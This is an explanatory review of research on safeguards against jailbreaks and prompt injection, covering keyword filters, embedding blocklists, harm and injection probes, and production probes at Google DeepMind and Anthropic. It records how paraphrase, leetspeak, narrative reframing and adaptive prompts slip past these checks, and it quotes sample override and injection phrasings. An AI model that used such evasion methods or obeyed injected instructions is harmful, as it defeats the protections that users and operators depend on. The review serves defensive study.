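Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, measured how much rewording prompts weakens a keyword filter. The filter consisted of eight regular expressions for well-known phrases from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot ignore its rules. Some of the patterns also caught attempts to extract the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot.

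Maiorano put the filter in front of a small program that stood in for a chatbot and mostly echoed what it received. A scanner sent 17 fixed test prompts, including six jailbreaks and two attempts to extract the system prompt. It recorded a finding each time a reply showed a weakness, and one prompt could produce several.

The eight patterns removed every finding in these two categories. Maiorano then tested the filter on a separate set of 60 prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each:

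| Category | Findings on the fixed set, without and with the filter | Blocked in original wording | Blocked after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 12 and 0 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Attempts to extract the system prompt | 3 and 0 | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |

Paraphrasing lowered the block rate by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 for extraction attempts, but the filter had already missed at least three-quarters of the new prompts in their original wording. Several of its eight patterns match, almost by name, the techniques in the fixed set of 17 prompts, so it scored perfectly on that set mainly because its list contained the phrases being tested. Testing the filter only on those prompts would make it seem far better than it is.

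The size of the drop is uncertain because only six of the original requests were blocked. For jailbreaks in their original wording, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 42%. Maiorano's significance tests gave p = 0.04 for jailbreaks and 0.02 for extraction attempts. The tests treated the paraphrases as independent, although each group of five came from one original, so the evidence is probably weaker than these p-values suggest.

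A drop was also very likely because Gemini was instructed to avoid the original prompt's trigger words, which are what the filter looks for. The result therefore applies to people who deliberately avoid suspicious words. Ordinary users who happen to reword a request would probably keep some of them. Maiorano also checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases to see whether they kept the original purpose, so some of the others may have become harmless.

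The study has a single author, and its targets were much simpler than real chatbots. That simplicity has little effect on the block rates, because a regular expression matches the same text whatever program it protects. But the consequences of getting past the filter could be less serious with a real model, which might refuse many of those prompts.

Maiorano tried to test that by putting the real Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same patterns. The block rates didn't change, and Maiorano concluded that the model's safety training added nothing measurable. But the test counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained the words "cannot help with that", so it would have missed refusals worded differently. An earlier version looked for "I'm sorry" and could produce false alarms, because a stand-in program also used that phrase in its ordinary replies.

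### Why limits on use did not weaken

Maiorano also tested a target that restricted usage without checking the content of prompts. It accepted at most five requests a second from one address, capped replies at 4,096 tokens and allowed only one model. Paraphrasing made no difference, because these limits don't depend on the words in the prompt.

The limits alone don't stop forbidden requests sent at normal speed, so a single request for Dana's salary would pass. In the first run, the test sent its prompts in quick succession, and targets with the rate limit appeared to block 98–100% of them. When Maiorano spaced the prompts 300 milliseconds apart, the target with only these limits blocked none, either before or after paraphrasing.

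Rate limits can still help a filter by restricting how many rewordings a person can try. Someone could send all 3,125 versions of the salary request in under eleven minutes at five requests a second, but would need more than five months at 20 requests a day.

In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a public contest, 839 participants tried to make a simulated email assistant send a message that its user hadn't asked for. They used prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that a model reads as data, here an incoming email. Teams that eventually got past a trained text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success. The number varied widely, so a limit of 89 attempts would not have stopped every team.

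Attempts also count under the suspension rule in the Chinese standard, but only if the provider detects them. Rewordings that pass the filter therefore don't bring a user closer to suspension.

### A word check inside a search system

Bin Munir and colleagues tested a word check against an attack that works only if it uses particular words. Some chatbots search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches along with the user's question. An attacker can plant a document that opens with an expected question, so that it ranks high in the search, and then states a false answer.

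Repeating the question leaves a pattern that is easy to detect. The check compares the user's question with the first 20 tokens of each document. One of its measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If A has eight different tokens, B has ten and they share six, then J = 6 / (8 + 10 − 6) = 0.5. The check also measures the overlap in sequences of two and three tokens. It discards the document if either measure exceeds 0.8.

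On 100 questions from the Natural Questions collection, the check alone reduced the share of successful attacks from 67% to 4%. Bin Munir and colleagues then paraphrased the question at the start of each planted document. After that, the check removed an average of only 0.01 documents per query, or 0.15 on another collection, HotpotQA, though an earlier step had already removed some of the planted documents.

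Paraphrasing had almost no effect on the retrieval of the attacker's planted documents. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.97 of the five planted per question still reached the top 50 search results. The search compares embeddings, which change little when someone paraphrases a question, while the check compares words, which can change completely. A word-based safeguard is weak whenever the system behind it can handle rewordings that the safeguard can't detect. A keyword filter has this weakness if its chatbot can interpret "How much does Dana earn in a year?"

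The earlier step used embeddings too. It computed a vector for each document with a second model, grouped the documents and kept only the largest group. On its own, it reduced the share of successful attacks from 67% to 33% when the planted documents repeated the question, and from 45% to 32% in a slightly different setup where they paraphrased it. The step prevented fewer attacks after paraphrasing but still worked, while the word check had almost no effect. The embedding step took only about 13 milliseconds per query.

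### Blocking by similarity

An embedding blocklist is an intermediate option between a keyword filter and a guard model. It stores a vector for each forbidden sentence, computes a vector for each new sentence, and blocks the new sentence if its vector is close enough to a stored one. It can therefore catch a paraphrase that shares few words with the original, without a separate entry for each version.

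It is hard to decide how close a text must be to a blocked sentence to count as a match. Most blocklists use one threshold for all entries, but paraphrases of some sentences lie further from the original than paraphrases of others. For the second phase of the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues built a blocklist from the successful attacks of the first phase and gave each sentence its own threshold.

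They call this a conformal blocklist, after a statistical method that turns past examples into a guaranteed error rate. For each blocked sentence s, a language model writes k paraphrases, and the system measures their distances from s. The operator chooses an acceptable miss rate α, and the threshold is

θₛ = the ⌈(1 − α)(k + 1)⌉-th smallest of the k distances,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The system blocks a new sentence if its distance from any s is at most θₛ.

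With 19 paraphrases and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest distance. Another paraphrase from the same language model is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th by distance. The blocklist misses it only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%.

In the contest, GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, and an OpenAI embedding model produced the vectors. Abdelnabi and colleagues used the strictest setting, which sets the threshold at the largest of the k distances. With 19 paraphrases, this threshold would miss at most one new paraphrase in 20.

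The guarantee covers only random paraphrases written by the same model in the same way, so it doesn't cover a sentence that a person rewrites until it passes. Abdelnabi and colleagues state that it doesn't hold for people who adapt to the blocklist or reword their attacks by other means.

It also doesn't measure false alarms. A single loose paraphrase can raise a sentence's threshold and bring harmless sentences within range. Separate thresholds can't help if a harmless sentence is closer to the blocked one than a true paraphrase is, as often happened in the triplet test.

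The contest doesn't show how much the blocklist helped, because in the second phase Abdelnabi and colleagues also updated the detectors, changed the system prompt and removed special tokens from the emails. Participants still found attacks that worked, and 23 teams solved one of the easier levels. No team got past all the defences combined when the assistant ran on GPT-4o mini.

Even with good thresholds, a blocklist catches only sentences that resemble its entries. In the staff chatbot, an entry for "What is Dana's salary?" might also catch "How much does Dana earn in a year?" But a request to complete a draft budget could be closer to the finance team's everyday messages than to any question about pay.

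## Harm classifiers that learned trigger words

A probe on a model's last layer can in principle use everything the model has computed about a request, so it ought to cope with rewording better than a keyword filter. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes recognise harm and concluded that they mostly recognise the typical phrasing and vocabulary of harmful prompts.

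They used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each prompt, they saved the last token's hidden state after the last layer. They then trained a support vector machine on the hidden states from one set of malicious prompts and one set of harmless ones. This type of classifier looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes.

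### High accuracy that doesn't carry over

The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the same two sets. Wang and colleagues then tried them on sets not used in training. The table gives three of the 14 results, in percent correct. The harmless training prompts always came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

| Model (layers) | Malicious training set | Familiar sets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
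|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (48) | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (80) | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The last two columns show recall, because those sets contain only malicious prompts. No probe caught half of either set, and probes on larger models did no better. The probe on Llama 3.1 70B caught about one malicious prompt in 200.

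These figures depend on a threshold fixed during training, and Wang and colleagues didn't report AUROC. The scores may simply have shifted below the threshold, in which case lowering it would recover some of the lost recall. But an operator couldn't choose the right threshold without seeing the new prompts, so the failure would still matter in practice.

### What the probes had learned

Wang and colleagues ran three studies to find out what the probes relied on. The first compared them with Naive Bayes classifiers, which count words or short word sequences and estimate how typical each one is of malicious prompts. On familiar data, these classifiers were right 84–100% of the time, and usually more than 95%. The malicious and harmless sets therefore differ so much in wording that a probe can score almost perfectly on that alone. This doesn't prove the probes used the same cues, since two classifiers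 can reach the same score in different ways.

The second study used GPT-4o to replace the harmful terms in the malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the prompts' form, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These prompts were now harmless, but the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them, depending on the model and training sets.

In the third study, GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions without changing their meaning. The table shows the results for AdvBench, in percent correct:

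| Model (layers) | Original | Made harmless, same form | Made harmless and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34) | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B (48) | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The content is equally harmless in the last two columns, so the difference comes from the phrasing. Wang and colleagues call this cue an "instructional pattern". Some of the effect may come from odd wording, because they told GPT-4o to pick replacements that sound or look like the original words. For example, "launder money" became "lauder clothes". Rephrasing would tend to smooth out such oddities as well as change the form.

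A probe that labelled every prompt in an unfamiliar form as harmless would also get the high scores in the last column, so those scores aren't evidence that the probes responded to the meaning of the rephrased prompts. Such a probe would miss reworded harmful requests, but the study didn't include any. The low recall on HarmBench and AdvBench suggests that the probes would miss them, although those sets may differ from the training prompts in topic as well as phrasing.

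Suppose the staff chatbot's developer trains a probe on requests such as "What is Dana's salary?" and on harmless instructions such as "Summarise this memo". The probe could learn to flag short questions about a named colleague. It would then flag "What is Dana's surname?" and miss the request to fill in Dana's line in a draft budget.

### Alarming words in harmless prompts

XSTest is a set of 450 prompts for measuring false alarms. It has 250 safe prompts, many of which contain words that sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe prompts that use similar words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program, and its unsafe counterpart is about killing a person.

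Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts. They took this as evidence that the probes also respond to trigger words, vocabulary common in malicious prompts.

The evidence for trigger words is weaker than the evidence for phrasing. The Python question contains the alarming verb "kill", but it also has the short how-to form that many malicious prompts share. In the second study, prompts with that form and no harmful terms caused at least as many false alarms. One could isolate the verb's effect by replacing it with "stop" and checking whether the false alarms disappear.

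In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each kind of harm, and ranked the words in a separate collection of text by the probes' scores. At layer 11 of 32, the top words for employment scams included "culprit" and "website", but also "say", "top" and "stopped". Each probe learned from only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones, so accidental associations like these are to be expected.

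### Deeper layers fail too

If early layers held wording and later layers held meaning, a probe on a later layer should have avoided these mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained probes on the first, middle and last layers, using Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval. All of them did well on familiar data, with 94–98% correct at the first layer and over 99% at the other two. Their recall on AdvBench was poor at every depth:

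| Model (layers) | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34) | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B (48) | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

Probes on the first layer did worst in each model, by 8 to 18 points, which fits the view that this layer holds less information about meaning. But probes on deeper layers still missed more than half of the malicious prompts, so reading a later layer isn't enough to stop a probe from relying on wording.

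Shah and colleagues found a larger effect of depth when their probes read the output of attention in Llama 3.1 8B. Recall on HarmBench was high in the intermediate layers and fell towards both ends. When the probes read the residual stream, as those of Wang and colleagues did, recall was generally low and peaked somewhat below the middle. Recall was much lower overall in Qwen2 7B. The best layer depends on the model and on which vectors the probe reads, and choosing a good layer doesn't reliably solve the problem.

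### Is harm missing from the hidden states?

The results have two possible explanations. The hidden states may not represent a general notion of harm, in which case no probe could find one. Or they may represent one, but the probes learned wording instead because it was enough to sort the training examples.

Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation, concluding that the models can recognise harm but the probes fail to use this ability. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5–100% of them correctly. However, the prompts came from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, and vocabulary alone may be enough to tell most of the harmful prompts in such sets from the safe ones. Asking the models about the bread recipes and the XSTest prompts would have been a stronger test.

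They also plotted the hidden states and found that malicious prompts lay close to their harmless copies. This is weak evidence that the states don't encode harm, because such a plot shows only the directions in which the states vary most. A classifier can use a direction that contributes little to the overall variation, as happened with word senses in GPT-2.

### Shortcut learning

The second explanation is a case of shortcut learning, in which a classifier learns a cue that predicts the labels in its training data but isn't the property the researcher cares about. As with the embedding models that failed on swapped words, once an easy cue works, learning a subtler one helps little.

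Harm classifiers can learn shortcuts especially easily from collections of prompts, because many collections contain only one class. Of the 18 datasets Fomin (2026) assembled in *When Benchmarks Lie*, six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. For those 11, any sign of which dataset a prompt came from also reveals its label. For example, email formatting can indicate a harmless prompt merely because one of the harmless datasets consists of emails.

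Fomin measured the effect by leaving out each dataset in turn, training on the rest and testing on the missing one. A probe on the last of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary testing and 0.912 on the left-out datasets. Across four models, AUROC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into a large number of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature j has a weight wⱼ in the full classifier and a weight wⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎ in the classifier trained without dataset i. Its retention is the lowest ratio between them:

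rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ₍₋ᵢ₎ / wⱼ)

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is left out, its retention is 0.1, so most of its apparent value came from that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts by this measure. But David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, note that the earlier tests did not show that these features caused the drop. Reweighting the examples and several other standard remedies didn't close the gap either.

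More varied training data seems to help. Fomin's last-layer probe, trained on all the datasets except HarmBench, classified 43% of HarmBench correctly from the last token of the user's message and 65% from the last token before the model's answer. The corresponding probes of Wang and colleagues, each trained on a single malicious dataset, detected 29% and 7.5%. The comparison is rough because the two studies also differ in other ways.

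Some researchers still test probes only on data from the dataset used to train them. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, tested each one on the dataset it had learned from, and reported F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three datasets. They inferred that the hidden states already contain information about safety. They may be right, but a probe that had learned only wording could also have scored well on these tests.

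### An experiment that separates the explanations

Telling the two explanations apart requires training data in which the label can't be predicted from the wording. If the hidden states don't represent harm, a probe trained on such data should do no better than a classifier given only the text. If narrow training data was the problem, the probe should do clearly better, including on new topics and phrasings.

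In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) ran a similar experiment with probes trained on XSTest, where the safe and unsafe prompts share their alarming words. He sorted the prompts into eight groups, each with safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. For comparison, he trained classifiers on words, word pairs or short strings of characters from the same prompts.

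Tsatsos then trained the probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, a separate collection whose harmless prompts also sound dangerous. The table gives AUROC on both tests and the share of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that the probes flagged. The layer numbers, counted from zero, are those used for OR-Bench.

| What the classifier read | XSTest | OR-Bench | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
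| Text only (best version) | 0.73 | 0.64 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, layer 18 of 28 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 17 of 32 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, layer 40 of 48 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, layer 43 of 64 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 29% |

The XSTest results are good evidence that the hidden states contain information about harm beyond the words of the prompt. In all four models, the probe beat the text classifier on each of the eight groups. For these results, Tsatsos used the training data to choose among all the layers, and the chosen layer was never in the first quarter.

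On OR-Bench, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. But they flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so they were reacting to prompts that sound harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of those in OR-Bench, which makes it more likely that shifted scores caused part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found.

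The probes could have succeeded on XSTest by combining the meanings of a few words, such as a violent verb and a human target, rather than by detecting purpose. A text classifier trained on 450 prompts can't do this well, because it has no information showing that "neighbour" and "colleague" both refer to people. A stronger comparison would give the text classifier vectors that already contain word meaning.

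David and Fomin's experiment suggests that the information a probe needs can also become easier to read if the model's task calls for computing it. After each prompt, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify the prompt, and they read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. This raised AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points on average. Asking the model to choose between the labels "A" and "B", with no meaning given, worked about as well as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". They therefore don't claim that their probe detects true harmfulness.

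### Queries with misleading wording

*Structured but Silent* (2026) included the stronger comparison, but it studied what a request would require of an AI assistant, not whether the request was harmful. Choo, Song and colleagues trained probes to predict three yes-or-no labels: whether the assistant needs outside information, whether it has to process the information in some way, and whether it has to change something, for instance by making a booking.

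Half of the 1,600 training queries may also have contained topic cues. For the other half, the researchers wrote each scenario in eight versions, one for each combination of labels, so a query's topic revealed little about its labels. They then built 220 test queries whose wording suggests a wrong answer. One states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a need to check live data, but the answer is in the query.

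The table shows how often each method got all three labels right, where random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time:

| Method | Ordinary queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and character sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 94.0% | 60.5% |

The probes did much better than the embeddings on misleading queries, so their advantage doesn't come simply from having vectors that carry meaning. Their accuracy still fell by more than 33 points, which suggests they relied partly on wording. Results for three other models were similar.

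The probes read a different layer for each label. The probe for the "changing something" label used layer 16 and was right on 97% of the misleading queries aimed at that label, compared with 79% for word counts. The probe for the "processing" label used layer 7, within the first quarter of the model, and scored 67%, compared with 56% for the best text method. Probes can therefore read some information about what a request requires from early layers, though less reliably.

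When asked for the labels directly, with four examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored only 68% on ordinary queries. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found direct questions far more accurate than probes on unfamiliar data. So a probe isn't inherently worse than a direct question, and how they compare depends a lot on the training examples and on what the researcher asks the model to judge.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

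Companies that deploy probes face these problems on real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes the company has deployed. The probes in the study read a single layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The training data includes attack requests, ordinary user traffic and "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that resemble attacks. Security experts selected the short hard negatives, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. Hard negatives make vocabulary a less useful shortcut, because words about hacking appear in both attacks and harmless requests. The researchers set the threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

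All the test sets differed from the training data in some way. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe the researchers selected for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with an instruction to classify the request:

| Test | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless ordinary requests flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
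| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all the tokens. If 20 tokens of a request score 5 each and 100,000 tokens of surrounding code score −1 each, the average is almost exactly −1. The selected probe computes weighted averages over stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest, so a long text can't dilute a short request. Both probes read the same layer, and neither had long prompts in its training data. The improvement came from how the selected probe combined tokens and from its more flexible classifier.

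That change helped little with the narratives, in which another model had reframed the request as a story. The selected probe missed five times as many of these attacks as short, plainly worded ones. Some of the other probes missed fewer but did worse in other ways. One missed only 14% of the narratives but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

The selected probe raised false alarms on hard negatives far less often than the classifiers in the academic studies did on XSTest or OR-Bench. Training on hard negatives probably helped, but Kramár and colleagues didn't report results for a version trained without them, and the test prompts were different.

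### Anthropic's probes for Claude

Anthropic's probes are meant to detect requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4, using synthetic examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, explains that a language model generates such examples from written rules about what is allowed and forbidden, and that the developers add large pools of harmless text to limit false alarms.

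This probe reads every layer of the model at once. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards. None of these people's attempts had been used as training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and versions that read fewer layers always did worse. Different layers therefore seem to supply information that the others lack, which is another reason to doubt that reading a single deep layer is best.

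Unlike the others in this section, the probe also keeps running while the model writes its answer. This is an advantage because a useful answer to even a thoroughly disguised request often has to state the dangerous content more openly. The low success rate therefore does not measure how well a probe recognises a reworded request from the request alone.

Like the academic probes, this one had trouble with harmless text that resembles harmful text. It flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifier models did, even though they all had the same false-alarm rate on general conversations. Anthropic therefore doesn't let the probe block anything by itself. When its score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

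In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, participants found one serious weakness. The probe and the classifier models tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either could alone. Google DeepMind's researchers reached a similar result by sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of requests that their probe classified with the least confidence.

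## Detecting prompt injection at the first, middle and last layers

The harm probes learned wording at every depth, largely because wording was enough to classify their training examples. One study of prompt injection compared layers more closely by testing detectors at the first layer, two-thirds of the way up and at the last layer on the same prompts, some with altered spelling.

Prompt injection, the attack used in the email contest, is an attempt to divert a language model from its intended task by placing instructions in the text it processes. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the instruction is in the user's message, as when an employee tells the staff chatbot to disregard its rules and list everyone's pay. In indirect injection, it is in outside material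 the system reads, such as a job application the chatbot has to summarise. Both are possible because the model receives the developer's rules, the user's message and any outside text as one sequence of tokens, with no firm boundary between them.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites a prompt injection attack in which one crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data without the user clicking anything. It also reports that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes in many of its products.

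A prompt injection can contain no harmful words. "Send the file to this address" is an ordinary instruction when it comes from a user, but an attack when it comes from a web page. Some injections should therefore be very hard to detect from wording alone.

### Reading an attack and changing the response

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They did most of the detailed work on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. They used a system prompt to give the model the role of a customer service agent that should discuss only one company's products. They sent it 300 prompts designed to override this role, and it complied with 28% of them.

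An initial probe, trained to tell attacks from harmless questions, was right at least 80% of the time at every layer, including the first.

They then used activation patching to find out where a change to the hidden state would change the model's behaviour. At each layer they averaged the last token's state over the runs in which the model had resisted an attack. They put this average in place of the last token's state in a run where the model had complied, and let it continue. The flip rate is the share of these runs in which the model now resisted:

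| Layer (of 36) | 1 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 3.6% | 7.1% | 15.5% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 88.1% |

The swap had little effect up to layer 18, but the flip rate rose sharply from layer 19. The flip rate also peaked late in the other four models, and no model showed a meaningful effect before 44% of its depth.

Any large disturbance might stop a model from complying, so the researchers also tested prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted. At layer 24, inserting the average resistant state raised the chance of resisting from 57% to 93%. Inserting the average compliant state left it almost unchanged, at 54%, and a random change of the same size lowered it to 15%. The effect at layer 24 therefore depends on what the inserted state contains.

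### What the gap means

Wen and colleagues conclude that the model detects an attack early and acts on it late, but their two measurements concern different things. The probe tested whether an attack was present, while the swap tested what determines whether the model complies. A model could represent the attack clearly at layer 1 even if nothing at that layer determines its response.

Another test in the same study supports this reading. The researchers ran Mistral 7B, a 32-layer model, as an agent that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email or a calendar. As early as the first layer, a probe could perfectly distinguish injected tool results from clean ones. But a probe for whether the agent would obey the injection reached an AUROC of only 0.72 at its best layer on one benchmark and 0.54 on another.

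The low flip rates in the early layers also don't show that those layers lack useful information, because the swap changes only the last token's state. The states of the tokens before it still contain the words of the attack, and attention in later layers can bring them back to the last position, undoing the effect of an early swap.

Layer 24 may not be where the model makes its choice. When Wen and colleagues replaced only the attention output or only the MLP output at that layer, the flip rate was 21.4% in each case. They infer that most of the signal comes from earlier layers, and they call layer 24 a point of leverage. A detector could in principle find the signal in those earlier layers.

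### A detector at three layers

Wen and colleagues predicted that the layer that most influenced behaviour would also be the best one for detecting prompt injection. They compressed each hidden state of Qwen3-4B from 2,560 numbers to 128, which kept about 90% of the variation, and trained a linear classifier on the result.

The test's 100 harmless queries were hard negatives, written with vocabulary typical of attacks. One such query for the staff chatbot might be "Can you ignore my previous question and show me the instructions for booking leave?", which shares the words "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" with many injections.

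| Layer (of 36) | AUROC against the hard harmless queries | Recall on attacks with letters swapped for digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.888 | 13.3% |
| 24 | 0.993 | 100% |
| 36 | 0.892 | 100% |

The result at the first layer depends heavily on which harmless queries are used. With 60 ordinary questions, a similar classifier at layer 1 had an AUROC of 1.00 on the same 300 attacks. With the hard queries, the layer 1 classifier ranked about 11% of attack-query pairs in the wrong order, compared with 0.7% at layer 24.

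This is partly because, at layer 1, the last token has attended to the rest of the prompt only once, when the vectors were still close to plain embeddings. A classifier there has little more than a weighted mixture of the prompt's words, which is enough when attacks and harmless questions use different words. It still reaches an AUROC of 0.888 on the hard queries, so the mixture retains some useful differences.

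The last layer did barely better than the first on this test. This may be because its states mainly serve to predict the next token, and the model may begin its replies to attacks and harmless questions in similar ways.

A ready-made text classifier for prompt injection scored only 0.709 on the hard queries. The probes had the advantage of training on attacks from the same collection, so this isn't a fair comparison between detection from text and detection from hidden states.

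### What the spelling test can and can't show

Leetspeak replaces letters with digits, so "inject" becomes "1nj3ct", which the tokenizer splits into different tokens. A layer-1 detector that has learned the usual tokens would probably miss it, especially since models do much of the work of repairing misspelt words in later layers.

The 13.3% recall is therefore good evidence that the first layer is vulnerable to spelling changes, but it is little evidence about other kinds of rewording. Wen and colleagues also tested synonym substitution, but their main text and appendices report the result only for layer 24, which caught every example. The five disguises they tested did not include paraphrase.

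A first-layer detector might do better on synonyms than on leetspeak, because "disregard" and "ignore" probably have related embeddings, while the fragments of "1gn0re" may not resemble either. It might still do badly on synonyms. Wen and colleagues claim that early layers process surface text while layer 24 captures intent, which goes further than their published comparison supports.

The detectors at layers 24 and 36 both caught every leetspeak attack, and layer 24's advantage over the last layer comes entirely from the hard harmless queries. The published comparison leaves out the layers between 1 and 24. Layer 16 would be the most informative of these to test, because swaps there rarely changed the model's behaviour. If a detector at layer 16 matched the one at layer 24, good detection wouldn't require the layer with the most influence on behaviour.

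Interpreting recall on disguised attacks also requires the false-positive rate on harmless queries with the same disguises. A detector that flagged all odd spelling would catch every leetspeak attack, but it would also flag a harmless question about holidays written in leetspeak. Measuring that rate would show whether detection at layer 24 depends on the attack itself or only on the strangeness of the text.

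### Varied prompts, agents and reasoning

Most of the prompts were synthetic, in English and limited to one message. When Wen and colleagues tried more varied attacks from two public collections, the flip rate in Qwen3-4B still peaked at layer 24, but at only 12.2%, compared with 1.1% for a random change of the same size. The layer where swaps work best therefore seems fairly stable, but their effect depends heavily on how uniform the prompts are.

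Two other public collections, which the researchers describe as more uniform in phrasing, gave flip rates of 70% and 66% at layer 24, compared with 13% and 32% for random changes. At layer 36, random changes produced exactly the same flip rates as the resistant average in both collections. High flip rates near the top of a model can therefore reflect general disruption, so they need a control at the same layer.

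The effect was also weaker in other kinds of model. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing before answering, the peak flip rate was 21%, at layer 31. In a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the peak was 6%, compared with 4% for a random change. For agents, swapping the state of one token did no better than a random change at any layer. Wen and colleagues suggest that, in reasoning models and agents, the choice to comply may be spread over many generated tokens.

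An adversary who tailored prompts to the detector cut its recall at layer 24 from 100% to 48%, at a 5% false-positive rate.

### Early layers that match late ones

Some studies find almost no difference between early and late layers. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the last token's state in Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers. The probe's AUROC was 0.971 at layer 4, 0.976 at layer 16 and 0.974 at layer 32.

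This probe's task was to predict which jailbreak attempts would succeed, not to detect injections. All 300 examples were jailbreak attempts, each combining one of 50 harmful requests with one of six versions of the system prompt. Five of those versions gave the model a personality, such as "agreeable" or "open".

The result seems to conflict with the idea that a model's response takes shape late, but the test may have been too easy. The researchers split the 300 examples into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth. They don't mention keeping all six versions of a request in the same part. If the versions were spread across parts, the probe could identify a request by its wording and predict the outcome that request had in training with another system prompt. An early layer would contain enough information for that.

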